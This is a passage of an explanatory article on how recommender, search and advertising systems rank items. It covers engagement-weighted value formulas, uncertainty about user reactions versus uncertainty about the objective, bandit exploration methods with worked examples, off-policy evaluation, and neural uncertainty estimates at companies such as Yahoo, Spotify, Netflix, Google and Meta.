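# Recommender, search and advertising systems that model uncertainty about what users want

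## How ranking systems score items, and what they can be unsure about

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a person, and in what order, from a collection far too large for anyone to look through. The items may be posts, videos, songs, news stories or goods for sale. Search engines and advertising systems do much the same job, with a typed query or an advertiser's bid as an extra input. Almost all of these systems learn from behaviour. They record what people click, watch, like and buy, predict what each person will do next, and put the items with the best predicted responses at the top.

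Most recommender, search and advertising systems give each item a single score, which is used as a proxy for what the person wants. Some deployed systems also show certain items partly to find out how people react, keep a probability distribution over what a person might prefer, or ask people what they want.

### From candidates to a page

Two companies have described their feeds in unusual detail. Meta, which owns Facebook, explains on its transparency site how it orders posts from a user's friends, Pages and Groups. X, formerly Twitter, published the working code of its "For You" feed on 13 August 2026, including the numerical weights. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, lists those weights.

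The Facebook and X feeds both begin with retrieval, a first pass that gathers candidates. Facebook collects recent posts from everyone and everything the user follows. X does the same, and also searches for likely matches among posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's walkthrough of X's code, a few thousand candidates are scored, 50 remain afterward and 35 reach the feed. For short videos, Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* describes a lightweight model that picks roughly 10 to 100 reels before the main predictions start.

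A ranking model then predicts a separate probability for each action this user might take on each candidate, such as a like, a reply, a share, a click on "not interested" or a report. Engagement means the actions a user takes on an item, including time spent watching. Meta runs more than 100 prediction models for the Facebook feed.

The next step turns these predictions into one number:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

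Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight that the platform gives to that action. A weighted sum like this is a value formula. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a paper that grew out of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, describe it as the typical core of a ranking algorithm, often with hundreds of further terms around it. Some of the weights X published in August 2026 were these:

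| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Sharing by copied link | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

Each weight multiplies the probability that this viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. Some people who saw these numbers wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X added a comment to the code to correct this. Suppose a user has a 5% chance of liking a post, a 1% chance of replying and a 0.005% chance of reporting it. The three terms are 0.025, 0.05 and −0.0117, for a score of about 0.063. The weight on reports is so large because a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, and would have almost no influence with a small weight.

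After scoring posts, X adjusts their scores and order before showing them. It multiplies the score of an author's second post by 0.625, the third by about 0.44, and so on down to a floor of 0.25. Posts from accounts the user does not follow lose a quarter of their score. Another step rearranges posts so that neighbouring ones are less alike, and then X inserts advertisements, follow suggestions and the occasional survey. X also moves one little-seen post from a small account up to around slot 15 or 16. This is a modest form of exploration, which means showing an item partly to learn about it and not only because the model predicts it will do best.

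### Why platforms aim at engagement

People at the company choose the weights, and they keep changing them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted this habit after an earlier code release. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, followed X's "not interested" weight from −43.2 in August 2026 through four changes to −55.72 some three months later. By then the weight on a like had gone up as well, to 0.708, so that measured in likes the penalty had actually shrunk, from about 86 to about 79. (Outsiders cannot confirm that X runs exactly what it publishes. Mick found that one switch in the ranking was missing from the public code.)

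Despite these revisions, the formula is still a fixed engagement target, in that the company decides which actions count and by how much, and the ranker takes the total as given. Meta lets the influence of each prediction vary between people, so reading time may count for more with someone who never presses the like button, but the company still chooses the list of actions.

Platforms rank by engagement partly because it is plentiful and easy to measure. The stronger reason is retention, meaning whether users keep coming back. Several platforms have kept some users on a roughly chronological feed for months or years, and Cunningham and colleagues report that those users spend less time on the platform and return less often. In 2020 experiments, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Users in a chronological group that Twitter began in 2016 saw about 38%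 fewer posts a day. This evidence is good, but it does not isolate the effect of engagement, because the chronological feeds were compared with the full production ranking, which also includes quality scores and many other terms.

Even a company that cares only about retention would find it hard to choose the right weights for its value formula. Cunningham and colleagues describe four levels of objective. The company's overall goal may be daily active users. Its teams are judged on results over six to twelve months, measured against a holdout, a group of users who stay on the older version. The company usually decides whether to launch a change based on an experiment of one or two weeks. Only the value formula operates each time someone opens the app. Working backwards from retention to the right weights would take many large, long experiments, and the workshop found no agreed method. YouTube's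 history shows that a formula can serve the company's own goal poorly. In 2012 YouTube stopped maximising clicks alone and began to count watch time too. Clicks dropped at first, and retention later rose.

### Unsure of the reaction, or unsure of the goal

The probabilities in a value formula can be wrong. Response uncertainty is not knowing how a user will react to an item. The weights can also be wrong, and so can the choice of which actions get a weight. Objective uncertainty is not knowing whether the predicted reaction reflects what the user wants.

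Suppose video A has been shown 10,000 times and liked 500 times, while video B has been shown 20 times and liked once. Both have a like rate of 5%. A system that keeps only that rate has a point estimate, a single prediction with no measure of its uncertainty, and will treat the two videos as equals.

A Bayesian system keeps a probability distribution over an item's possible like rates. It starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each rate is before any data come in, and updates it with every showing to produce the posterior. Suppose the prior is a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 19, which has a mean of 5% and carries as much weight as 20 showings. The posterior for A is then a beta distribution with parameters 501 and 9,519, and the posterior for B has parameters 2 and 38. Both have a mean of 5%, but 95% of A's posterior lies between 4.6% and 5.4%, while 95% of B's lies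 between 0.6% and 13.5%. The extra width is epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce. Chance variation would remain even if B's rate were known exactly, because nobody could say whether the next viewer would press the button.

The width of B's plausible range is a reason to show it. If B's true rate is 10%, finding out early brings many more likes later, and if it is 1%, the test wastes a few showings. An upper confidence bound rule, which ranks items by the top of their plausible range, would put B first until more data narrowed the range. Thompson sampling, which draws one value at random from each item's posterior and picks the item with the highest draw, would put B first about 41 times in 100.

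Now suppose the platform asks some viewers whether a video was worth their time, as Facebook does with posts, and predicts the answer for everyone else. The predicted chance of a "yes" is 60% for A and 30% for B. A like has a weight of 1 and a "yes" has a weight of 0.1. On point estimates alone, A scores 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.11 and B scores 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08, so A goes first, and the number of showings has played no part. Suppose that thousands more showings then reveal B's like rate to be 6%. A still leads, by 0.11 to 0.09. B would overtake it only if the weight on the survey answer were below about 0.033, and no quantity of likes can settle whether 0.033 or 0.1 is the better weight. (The survey answer is itself a prediction, so it brings some response uncertainty of its own.)

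Platforms know about this problem. Meta concedes that "no one prediction is a perfect gauge" of a post's value to a user, and gives this as its reason for combining many. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what the rules allow "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content", a remark that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which researchers surveyed 715 X users about their personal values and compared the answers with the posts in their feeds. X's algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that engagement simply measures what people want, although a values questionnaire doesn't directly measure what people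 want to read, and they may have good reasons to read things they disagree with.

Work on exploration usually assumes from the start that the objective is known. In *Epinet for Content Cold Start*, Jeon, Lyu and colleagues (2024) tested epinet, an add-on network that estimates the uncertainty in a larger model's predictions, on Facebook's short videos. They treat recommendation as a contextual bandit problem, in which an algorithm repeatedly picks an option based on information about the situation and receives feedback only on that option. They also assume that the designer has a concrete objective, which they represent by "a (known) reward function", in practice a weighting of likes, shares and similar signals. The task is then to maximize the average reward over time.

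Bandit theory needs a defined reward because researchers judge bandit algorithms by their regret, the difference between the reward an algorithm collects and the reward that the best choices would have brought. An algorithm can therefore have very low regret and still serve its users badly, if the defined reward doesn't match what they want.

### The feedback loop

Exploration matters for recommenders because they gather their own data. A user can only like a video that the system shows, so what it shows now determines what the model can learn from later.

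A video that 5% of viewers would like has a 36% chance of getting no likes in its first 20 showings. A ranker that relied on the raw like rate would then score it at zero and stop showing it, so the video would never collect the data needed to correct the error. Real models reduce this problem by using data from similar items. However, Jeon and colleagues describe the same problem at Facebook, where only about 1% of recommendations lead to a like. If the point estimate for a new video happens to be too low, the system never recommends it. The result is popularity bias, in which the system keeps showing items that already have a record instead of new ones.

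The loop also makes the objective harder to check. Cunningham and colleagues warn that comparing engagement and quality among the posts users saw can mislead an analyst about whether engaging posts tend to be poor ones. If a formula rewards both engagement and quality, a poor post gets into the feed only if its predicted engagement is high. The two will then look negatively correlated among the posts shown, even if they are unrelated across all the available posts.

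### The harms at issue, and Russell's proposal

Divisive or false content can rank high because it provokes reactions. In one 2021 study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Facebook and Twitter users shared posts about the opposing political side about twice as often as posts about their own. Clickbait attracts clicks with its headline but disappoints the people who click. People can have unwanted experiences, such as harassment, when a platform's automatic classifiers fail to recognise the posts that cause them. Popularity bias can contribute to narrowed exposure, in which a person sees a shrinking range of topics or sources. Compulsive use is scrolling or watching that people would prefer to cut down, but it adds to watch time like any other use.

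Exploration is most directly relevant to narrowed exposure. Better predictions do little to fix the other problems, because a system that predicts angry replies perfectly will still promote the posts that provoke them if it gives replies a high weight.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes that a machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. This uncertainty gives the machine a reason to ask questions and accept correction, which it would lack if it were certain of its objective. On this view, the machine should treat a click as evidence of what someone wants and weigh it against other evidence, instead of maximising clicks. Recommenders already infer preferences from behaviour on a vast scale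 (Facebook alone ranks feeds for more than two billion people), so they interest researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.

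## Bandit algorithms in news, music, film and shopping

The bandit problem is named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces several machines with unknown payout rates and learns about each one only by playing it. In a recommender, each news story or film image is a machine, showing it to a user is a play, and a click is a payout. In the contextual version, the payout rates also depend on the user and the time.

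Regret is an algorithm's shortfall from the best possible choices, added up over all visits. If showing each visitor the best story would get 6 clicks per 100 visits and the algorithm's choices get 5, regret grows by one click every 100 visits. A ranker that keeps showing the wrong story keeps losing clicks at this rate. A good bandit algorithm makes most of its mistakes early, so its regret grows more and more slowly.

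### Three rules for exploring

Epsilon-greedy is the simplest rule. With probability 1 − ε the system shows the item with the best record so far, and with probability ε it picks an item uniformly at random. If there are K items, the one with the best record appears with probability 1 − ε + ε/K and every other item with probability ε/K. An item that has failed thousands of times is therefore as likely to be picked at random as one that arrived a minute ago, and if ε stays fixed, the system never stops wasting showings on items it has already found to be poor.

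An upper confidence bound (UCB) rule directs exploration to the items with the least data by adding to each item's average reward a margin that shrinks as the item is shown more often. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) used a margin of α/√n, where n is the number of showings and α is a tuned constant. The rule picks the item with the highest total, which may have a high average or just few showings. If it has few showings, each failure lowers both its average and its margin. In the version without context, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of visits, which is the best possible rate.

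Thompson sampling draws a random value from each item's posterior and shows the item with the highest draw. The probability of showing an item therefore equals the probability, under the current posteriors, that it is the best, so the method needs no separate margin for uncertainty.

Suppose item A has 50 clicks from 1,000 showings and item B has 1 click from 30. With the beta prior used earlier (parameters 1 and 19), A's posterior has parameters 51 and 969 and a mean of 5%. B's posterior has parameters 2 and 48 and a mean of 4%. Thompson sampling would still show B in about 30% of visits, because B's posterior is so wide that its draw beats A's that often.

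If B then gets another 100 showings while A's record stays the same, B's share falls to about 15% with 3 new clicks, rises to about 39% with 5, and rises to about 77% with 8.

For the original pair, epsilon-greedy with ε = 10% would show B in 5% of visits, however much data B had. A UCB rule that used the top of each item's 95% range would compare 10.9% for B with 6.4% for A, and show B every time until B's range narrowed.

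The choice of prior matters while data are scarce. Basilico's (2018) conference slides, *Artwork Personalization at Netflix*, start from a uniform prior, which treats a 50% click rate as just as plausible as a 5% one. With that prior, B would get about 53% of visits at the start. Basilico also points out that UCB needs to update quickly because it makes the same choice until new results come in, whereas the random draws in Thompson sampling keep varying the choice between updates.

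### LinUCB and Yahoo's front page

Yahoo's front page had a prominent panel, the Today Module, that highlighted one story at a time from a pool its editors refreshed every hour. Stories went stale quickly and visitors differed, so there was no time to build up a separate record for every pairing of story and visitor. Li and colleagues designed LinUCB for this problem. It describes each visitor by a list of numbers, x, and fits a linear regression for each story. The story's score for that visitor is

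score = xᵀθ̂ + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x)

The first term, xᵀθ̂, is the predicted click rate for this visitor, where θ̂ holds the story's estimated regression coefficients. The matrix A summarises the visitors who have already seen the story. The square root is the standard error of the prediction, up to a constant for the noise in clicks, and α sets how many of these standard errors to add. LinUCB shows the story with the highest score.

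The bonus is easiest to see when each visitor belongs to exactly one group and x records only which group. The square root is then 1/√(n + 1), where n counts how often people in that group have seen the story. A story with 9,999 showings to younger readers and 24 to older ones gets a bonus of α/100 for the younger group and α/5 for the older. The algorithm therefore explores a familiar story again when a new kind of reader arrives. (Neural versions of the method, which later systems use for short videos, replace the linear regression with a network.)

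In May 2009 Yahoo showed randomly chosen stories in a small share of visits. Li and colleagues replayed about 36 million of these events to estimate how various algorithms would have performed, with clicks as the reward. LinUCB's click rate was 12.5% above that of an epsilon-greedy rule that ignored who the visitor was. Most of this gain came from personalisation, though people often quote the figure as evidence for exploration under uncertainty. An epsilon-greedy rule with the same visitor features as LinUCB was 10.8% above the baseline, so LinUCB's confidence bonus raised the click rate by only about 1.5% over that rule.

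The bonus helped more when data were scarce. When the algorithms could learn from only 1% of the events, a version of LinUCB that shared information between stories got about 10% more clicks than epsilon-greedy with the same features. Data are similarly scarce in a large catalogue because each item is shown only a few times.

### Why systems log the probability of each choice

A policy is a rule for choosing which item to show in each context. Testing every new policy on live users is slow and may annoy them, so companies want to estimate a new policy's results from old logs. This is called off-policy evaluation because the logs were collected under a different policy.

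The obvious method, averaging an item's past clicks, gives wrong answers because sites show an item to some readers more often than others. Suppose a site has 1,000 younger and 1,000 older readers, and it showed story B to younger readers with probability 0.9 and to older ones with probability 0.1. Younger readers click on B 10% of the time and older ones 2%. The log then holds 90 clicks from 900 younger readers and 2 clicks from 100 older ones, a click rate of 9.2%. If the site showed B to everybody, the rate would be 6%.

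Inverse propensity scoring corrects this by dividing each reward by the probability of the choice that produced it. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, give the formula

estimated value of new policy = (1/N) × Σ (r / p), summed over the events where the new policy would have made the logged choice

Here r is the reward, p is the logged probability and N is the number of events in the whole log. In the example, the 90 clicks count as 90/0.9 = 100 and the 2 clicks count as 2/0.1 = 20. Dividing 120 by 2,000 gives the correct 6%.

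The method fails if the old policy never made a choice the new one would make, because the log then holds nothing to reweight. Very small probabilities also make estimates erratic, because a single click on a choice with probability 0.001 counts as 1,000 clicks. With enough exploration, however, one log can be used to compare many policies. Agarwal and colleagues cite a calculation that the data needed for 21 A/B tests could evaluate a billion policies.

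Yahoo's random traffic allowed a simpler version. In *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010), Li, Chu and colleagues stepped through the log and kept only the events where the new algorithm picked the story the visitor saw. With about 20 stories in the pool, this keeps about one event in 20, so a log of 40 million events leaves roughly 2 million. They compared the results with live traffic, in which Yahoo was running three epsilon-greedy models. Editorial rules shifted the absolute click rates from day to day, but the comparisons between models largely held up. This is good support for the method, although the 12.5% figure for LinUCB comes from replay, not a live launch.

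A bandit system has to log the probability of each choice when it makes that choice. Agarwal and colleagues describe how editors at MSN, Microsoft's news site, sometimes lock a breaking story in place, overriding the algorithm's pick. A typical system would then log the editors' story with the probability of the algorithm's pick, which would make every later estimate wrong.

### MSN, Spotify and Netflix

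The need for logged probabilities helps explain why so many companies chose epsilon-greedy, the crudest of the three rules. Its exact probability of choosing each item is easy to calculate. Under Thompson sampling, that probability is hard to compute. UCB involves no randomness, so its chosen item has a probability of 1 and every other item has 0.

Microsoft's Decision Service, a forerunner of its Personalizer product, ordered editor-selected stories on MSN's home page. It used epsilon-greedy with ε = 33%, an unusually high rate of exploration that was perhaps tolerable because editors had chosen every story. The reward was a click on the top story. Agarwal and colleagues report that in a two-week A/B test against the editors' own ordering, clicks rose by more than 25% in one part of the page and by 5.3% in another with ten times the traffic. Earlier machine learning systems had failed to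 beat the editors. MSN made the service the default for logged-in users in early 2016.

News also changes quickly, so MSN's system deployed a new model every five minutes and reset its learning rate daily. Researchers are still working on how to handle such change. *A Practical Algorithm for Feature-Rich, Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Loh, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) combined Thompson sampling with estimates drawn from similar past cases. In tests on recorded data from Microsoft News, its algorithm got 12.4% more clicks than other algorithms.

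Spotify's home page arranges music in rows called shelves, each with a title that explains the recommendation. In *Explore, Exploit, and Explain*, McInerney, Lacker and colleagues (2018) built a bandit called Bart that chose the items and the explanations together, with a stream as the reward. They illustrated the small-sample problem with two items that have the same true click rate of 10%. After ten showings each, the items' observed rates would be equal only 31.3% of the time.

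Bart explored with epsilon-greedy and reweighted its training data by the logged probabilities, so that the model learned roughly what it would have learned from random recommendations. McInerney and colleagues tested Bart offline and in a live A/B test. According to Yan's *Bandits for Recommender Systems*, a practitioner's survey, Spotify limited the risk to users by exploring only among 100 items that another model had judged relevant. Exploration therefore could not reach songs that the other model had overlooked.

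Netflix uses a bandit to choose the picture that represents a film or series. Its earlier bandit was used to find the one image that would earn the most plays, as Chandrashekar, Amat and colleagues explain in *Netflix Artwork Personalization Through Multi-Armed Bandit Testing*. The later one chooses an image for each member. Basilico measures success by the "take fraction", the share of showings that lead to a play. After a successful A/B test, Netflix rolled the system out to more than 130 million members. Lesser-known titles benefited most, perhaps because members have few other clues about them. The gains were smaller than replay had predicted, because a better picture for one title can take plays from another.

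### Recent tests at Spotify and Target

Bandits now also choose the mix of content on a page. Most listening on Spotify is to music, so a recommender trained on past behaviour tends to neglect podcasts. A common remedy, calibration, matches the mix of recommendations to what each user consumed before. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a bandit to choose the mix for the moment, based on features such as the time of day and the device. The system then balances each shelf's predicted relevance against its fit with that mix. The bandit's reward is 1 if the user streams anything from the page.

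This bandit explores only 1.5% of the time. Uniformly random mixes strayed too far from users' tastes, so Feijer and colleagues also tried sampling near each user's past mix, which worked better. In an A/B test against calibration to the previous 90 days, the rate at which podcast recommendations led to streams rose by 36.6%. The overall rate rose by 3.93% and total listening time by 1.28%. The new system also had a neural network and information about context, so the test doesn't show how much the exploration contributed. Spotify deployed the system in March 2025.

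The American retailer Target has tested LinUCB on product pages that people reach from search engines and social media. Most of these visitors have not logged in, so Target knows little about them. *Designing for the Next Click* (Rath, Stiegler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses and arranges 7 of 18 carousels of recommended products, with a click as the reward. The test ran for almost two weeks on 30% of traffic, split evenly between the system and a fixed ordering. Clicks rose by 4.9% on the web and 2.4% in the app, while the order rate rose by 2.8% on the web and 0.23% in the app. The fixed ordering was the same for every kind of product, so it was a weak baseline for any adaptive system.

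Yahoo's and Microsoft's work shows that bandit algorithms can be compared offline, contrary to Rath and colleagues' claim that this is inherently infeasible because the logs lack results for the choices not made. The claim is fair for Target's own system, since LinUCB doesn't randomise its choices. Target could have made such comparisons possible by using a small share of random orderings and logging their probabilities. Live tests would still be useful. Spotify's engineers write in *Why We Use Separate Tech Stacks for Personalization and Experimentation* that a bandit is itself a system that needs A/B tests.

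### Exploration from noise in model fitting

Some researchers doubt that a system needs an explicit exploration rule. *RIE-Greedy* (Li, de Queiroz Casanova and colleagues, 2025), a paper with two authors from the marketing software company Braze, argues that ordinary model training can already supply enough randomness. Its example is boosting, which builds a prediction by adding small decision trees one at a time. To avoid fitting noise, practitioners set aside a random part of the data and stop adding trees when predictions on that part no longer improve.

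Suppose the starting model predicts the same result for two offers, and the first tree separates them. That tree is kept only if the same offer leads in both parts of the data. When the offers are close, a random split often puts different offers in the lead in the two parts, so training stops and the system picks at random. When one offer is clearly better, the tree is nearly always kept and the system picks the leader. The chance of picking the weaker offer is roughly the p-value of a one-sided test for a difference between them, which is close to how often Thompson sampling would pick it. With 100 trials of each offer and success rates of 60% and 50%, both methods would pick the weaker offer about 8% of the time.

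The proof covers only two options and no context. The evidence for richer cases comes from simulations built from about 200,000 decisions in an email campaign, where the reward was a customer extending a service contract within three days. In a simplified version with 18 offers, carefully tuned exploration rules beat early stopping alone. In the full version, with 113 features describing each customer, every method did about equally well, even a greedy one without early stopping, because differences among customers already led to varied offers. When customers' preferences shifted partway through, models with early stopping adapted faster, and adding explicit exploration helped little or did harm.

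These results suggest that a company with varied customers and frequently retrained models may need less deliberate exploration than theory implies. But incidental exploration doesn't give the company a probability to log with each offer. Every customer with the same features gets the same offer until the next retraining, and working out how likely that offer was would mean refitting the model many times. The company wouldn't have to design an exploration rule, but evaluation would be harder than with epsilon-greedy.

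### The rewards these systems maximised

| System | What it chose | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo front page | Highlighted news story | Click |
| MSN home page | Order of news stories | Click |
| Spotify home page, 2018 | Items and explanations | Stream |
| Netflix artwork | Image for each title | Play |
| Spotify home page, 2025 | Mix of music and podcasts | Any stream from the page |
| Target product pages | Order of carousels | Click |
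| *RIE-Greedy* simulation | Email offer | Contract extension |

Every one of these systems took its reward as given, and none had any representation of objective uncertainty.

Some of the companies checked their reward against other measures. On MSN, visits per user and visit length held steady or improved while clicks rose, which Agarwal and colleagues take as evidence that clicks were a sound target there. This is some reassurance, though visits are also a form of engagement. MSN's system also waited ten minutes after each showing before learning from it, because clickbait attracts fast clicks and would otherwise have gained a temporary advantage. At Netflix, Basilico counts it as a bad outcome when someone starts a title and then abandons it, and relies on human designers to supply images that aren't misleading.

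Spotify's definitions were looser. Its patent on Bart, *Personalizing explainable recommendations with bandits*, gives click-through rate and the probability of consumption as examples of the "satisfaction" that the system predicts. McInerney and colleagues were more careful, listing among Bart's limitations that it "maximizes our defined reward, does it approximate user satisfaction?" Seven years later, Feijer and colleagues described their reward as short-term engagement and left longer-term satisfaction to future work.

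## Exploration inside the neural networks that rank short videos

LinUCB chose from about 20 stories at a time on Yahoo's front page and fitted a separate regression for each. Short-video services have far more items to choose from, since creators upload millions of videos to YouTube every day. These services rank videos with neural networks, which can apply what they learned from one video to others with similar features. To explore, a service also needs a measure of how uncertain the network's prediction is for each video, which an ordinary network doesn't provide.

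### Why a neural ranker gives only a point estimate

A neural network passes a numerical description of a user and a video through several layers of calculation with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Training changes the parameters in small steps until the predictions fit the logged behaviour. This produces one setting of the parameters, so the network makes one prediction for each pair of user and video.

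A predicted like rate of 5% describes only chance variation in whether viewers like a video. It doesn't measure how uncertain the network is about that rate, because the network may output 5% after training on thousands of similar videos or on none.

The beta distributions used earlier avoid this problem because they are simple to update. Each like adds one to the first parameter, and each showing without a like adds one to the second. A neural network has no such rule. Its exact posterior is a distribution over every possible setting of its parameters, which nobody can compute for a large network.

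An ensemble approximates that posterior with many copies of the network, each trained from a different random starting point. Their predictions are similar for familiar kinds of video, where there is plenty of data to constrain them, and differ for unfamiliar ones. Picking one copy at random and ranking by its predictions is an approximate form of Thompson sampling. The method works well, but Jeon and colleagues say it typically needs around 100 copies, and the computation required grows in proportion to that number. Facebook retrains its model for new videos every hour, so an ensemble would mean retraining around 100 models every hour.

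Dropout, which takes less compute, switches off random parts of a single network and measures how much its predictions vary. Jeon and colleagues reject it because this variation doesn't shrink to zero no matter how much data the network has seen, so it is a poor guide to what the system still has to learn.

Some short-video rankers estimate uncertainty but don't use it to explore. The system in *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) predicts a satisfaction score and a variance during training, and uses the variance to adjust how much it learns from each example. When it ranks videos for users, it uses only the score. The watch-time model in *Explicit Uncertainty Modeling for Video Watch Time Prediction* (2025) also ranks videos without its uncertainty estimate. Both designs may produce better point estimates, and they add no delay when someone opens the app, but they don't give uncertain videos any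 extra chance of being shown.

### Google's neural linear bandit

Google calculates uncertainty only for the last step of the network and ignores it in the rest. The final hidden layer of a ranking network turns each user-video pair into a list of numbers, φ, and the prediction is roughly a weighted sum of those numbers. A neural linear bandit treats this last step as a Bayesian linear regression. It resembles LinUCB with φ in place of hand-made visitor features, except that all videos share one regression.

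Suppose the log holds N examples, with features φᵢ and outcomes rᵢ. The regression first builds a matrix

H = λI + Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the prior, which assumes coefficients near zero. H records how much data the log contains about each pattern of features. The posterior over the regression coefficients is then a normal distribution with

mean θ̂ = H⁻¹ Σ φᵢrᵢ

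covariance = σ²H⁻¹

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the outcomes. For a new video with features φ, the predicted score has mean φᵀθ̂ and variance σ²φᵀH⁻¹φ. Thompson sampling draws a score from that distribution:

sampled score = φᵀθ̂ + ε × σ√(φᵀH⁻¹φ)

with ε drawn from a standard normal distribution. The system ranks videos by their sampled scores.

For example, suppose the last layer has two outputs, H has 10,000 and 100 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and σ is 0.2. Video A has features (1, 0), a pattern that is common in the log, so the standard deviation of its score is 0.2/100 = 0.002. Video B has features (0, 1), a rarer pattern, so its standard deviation is 0.2/10 = 0.02. If the predicted like rates are 6% for A and 5% for B, a ranker that uses point estimates always puts A first, while one that samples scores puts B first about 31% of the time.

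Adding an example to the matrix H takes little computation, but the computation needed to invert H grows with the cube of its width. Google therefore inverts it once per training run and uses the result until the next run. The width depends only on the last layer, so a layer with 256 outputs needs a 256-by-256 matrix, however large the rest of the network is. Once H is inverted, each candidate video needs only one small extra calculation.

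Linear regression is poorly suited to yes-or-no outcomes such as likes, because it can predict values below 0 or above 1. Google therefore takes the mean from the network's own prediction and uses the regression only for the variance. *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) adopts the same method at Pinterest, a service for saving and sharing images.

The method can underestimate uncertainty because the regression treats φ as correct. If the network gives an unfamiliar kind of video the same features as a familiar kind, the variance will be small and the system won't explore the unfamiliar kind, even though the prediction may be badly wrong.

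Google tested its neural linear bandit for six weeks on one of the largest short-video platforms, with 0.3% of traffic in each arm. Users in the test had more positive interactions with fresh videos, and the number of topics per user rose by 1.25%. The topic increase is modest, but the figure is useful because it measures the range of what each person watches, while most exploration studies count only how many videos attracted viewers.

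Pinterest's results help show how much a neural linear method improves on a simpler rule. The simpler rule gave each item a bonus of α/√(1 + βn), where n is the number of times people had seen the item and α and β are tuned constants. This rule treats two new images alike even if one closely resembles thousands of older ones. On the page of related images, the simple bonus raised engagement with little-explored items by 3.12%, and a neural linear version, using an upper confidence bound instead of random draws, added another 5.32%. Better input features for the ranking model had a much larger effect, at 18.52%. Gudmundsson and colleagues still use the simple bonus in an early ranking stage because it is easier to interpret.

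The variance falls as the number of examples in H rises, so changing the size of the training sample would unintentionally change how much the system explored. The researchers corrected for this by multiplying the bonus by √(N/N₀), where N₀ is a fixed reference size.

A production ranker predicts many responses at once. *Multi-Task Neural Linear Bandit for Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2024) extends Google's method to that case and lists clicks, likes, dislikes, shares and answers to satisfaction surveys as examples. Even with survey answers included, the variance measures only uncertainty about how users will respond.

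### Meta's epinet on Facebook Reels

The epinet imitates an ensemble with a single small network. It takes the same input as the main model plus a few random numbers, called the epistemic index and written z. Changing z changes the prediction, much as switching to another member of an ensemble would. The full prediction is

f(x, z) = base(x) + epinet(x, z)

where x describes the user and the video. The epinet itself has two parts. One is a prior network with random parameters that never change, so it gives a different arbitrary answer for each z. The other part learns. During training the system draws a z, makes a prediction, compares it with what the user did and adjusts the learning part. Over many draws, this part learns to cancel the arbitrary variation wherever there are data to fit. For unfamiliar videos it has had no reason to cancel anything, and the variation remains.

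With three values of z, a video of a familiar kind might get predictions of 4.9%, 5.0% and 5.1%, while an unfamiliar one might get 2%, 5% and 9%. One draw of z therefore acts as an approximate sample from the posterior. For each request, Meta's system draws a single z of five random numbers and scores all the candidates with it, which keeps the predictions consistent with one another. If that z implies that the user likes cooking videos more than expected, all the cooking videos tend to move up together.

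The method comes from *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021), which evaluated models by their joint predictions, the probabilities they give to several outcomes together. For example, if a trick coin has either two heads or two tails and we don't know which, we should predict a 50% chance of heads on one toss, the same as for a fair coin. But the chance of two heads in a row is 50% for the trick coin and 25% for the fair coin, because the trick coin's second toss always matches its first. Joint predictions therefore show whether a model can distinguish chance variation from its own ignorance. On a large image-recognition task, an epinet made much better joint predictions than large ensembles, with orders of magnitude less computation.

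*Scalable Neural Contextual Bandit for Recommender Systems* (Zhu and Van Roy, 2023) adapted the epinet to recommendation. In two large experiments, the adapted design raised click-through rates by at least 9% and user ratings by at least 6% compared with other neural bandits. Both experiments were offline, so they did not show whether an epinet would help on a live service.

Jeon and colleagues ran the first such test on Reels, Facebook's short-video service. They used the epinet in one of the sources that propose new videos, meaning those with fewer than 10,000 showings. The test lasted five days, with around 12 million users in each arm. The control arm ranked videos by a point estimate. New videos in the epinet arm got 17% more impressions overall than those in the control arm, where an impression means at least a quarter of a second on screen. The increase was largest for videos with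 the fewest earlier impressions, while videos with more earlier impressions lost a little traffic.

Likes per impression also rose, again most clearly for little-seen videos, and people watched a larger share of the videos to the end. This is encouraging because simply showing people more obscure videos would probably have lowered the like rate.

The test doesn't show how much of the gain came from the uncertainty estimate, because the epinet arm also had an extra network that the control arm lacked. This network, the base part of the formula above, combined the descriptions of users and videos in a richer way. A fairer control arm would have included it and left out only the epinet. Both arms also trained on a shared pool of data, although Jeon and colleagues argue that little information passed between the arms.

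The epinet affected only retrieval, and its proposals still had to pass through Facebook's ordinary ranker, which kept a quota for new videos. Meta trained the epinet on a single label, the watch score. A video of 20 seconds or more scored 1 if the user watched at least 20 seconds, a video of 10 to 20 seconds if the user finished it, and a shorter one if the user watched it through more than once. Likes and completed views improved more clearly than the watch score did, even though the epinet had learned to predict only the watch score. Because the system explored only to learn what people would keep watching, a video that people watched for 20 seconds and regretted would count as a success.

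### YouTube's Online Matching

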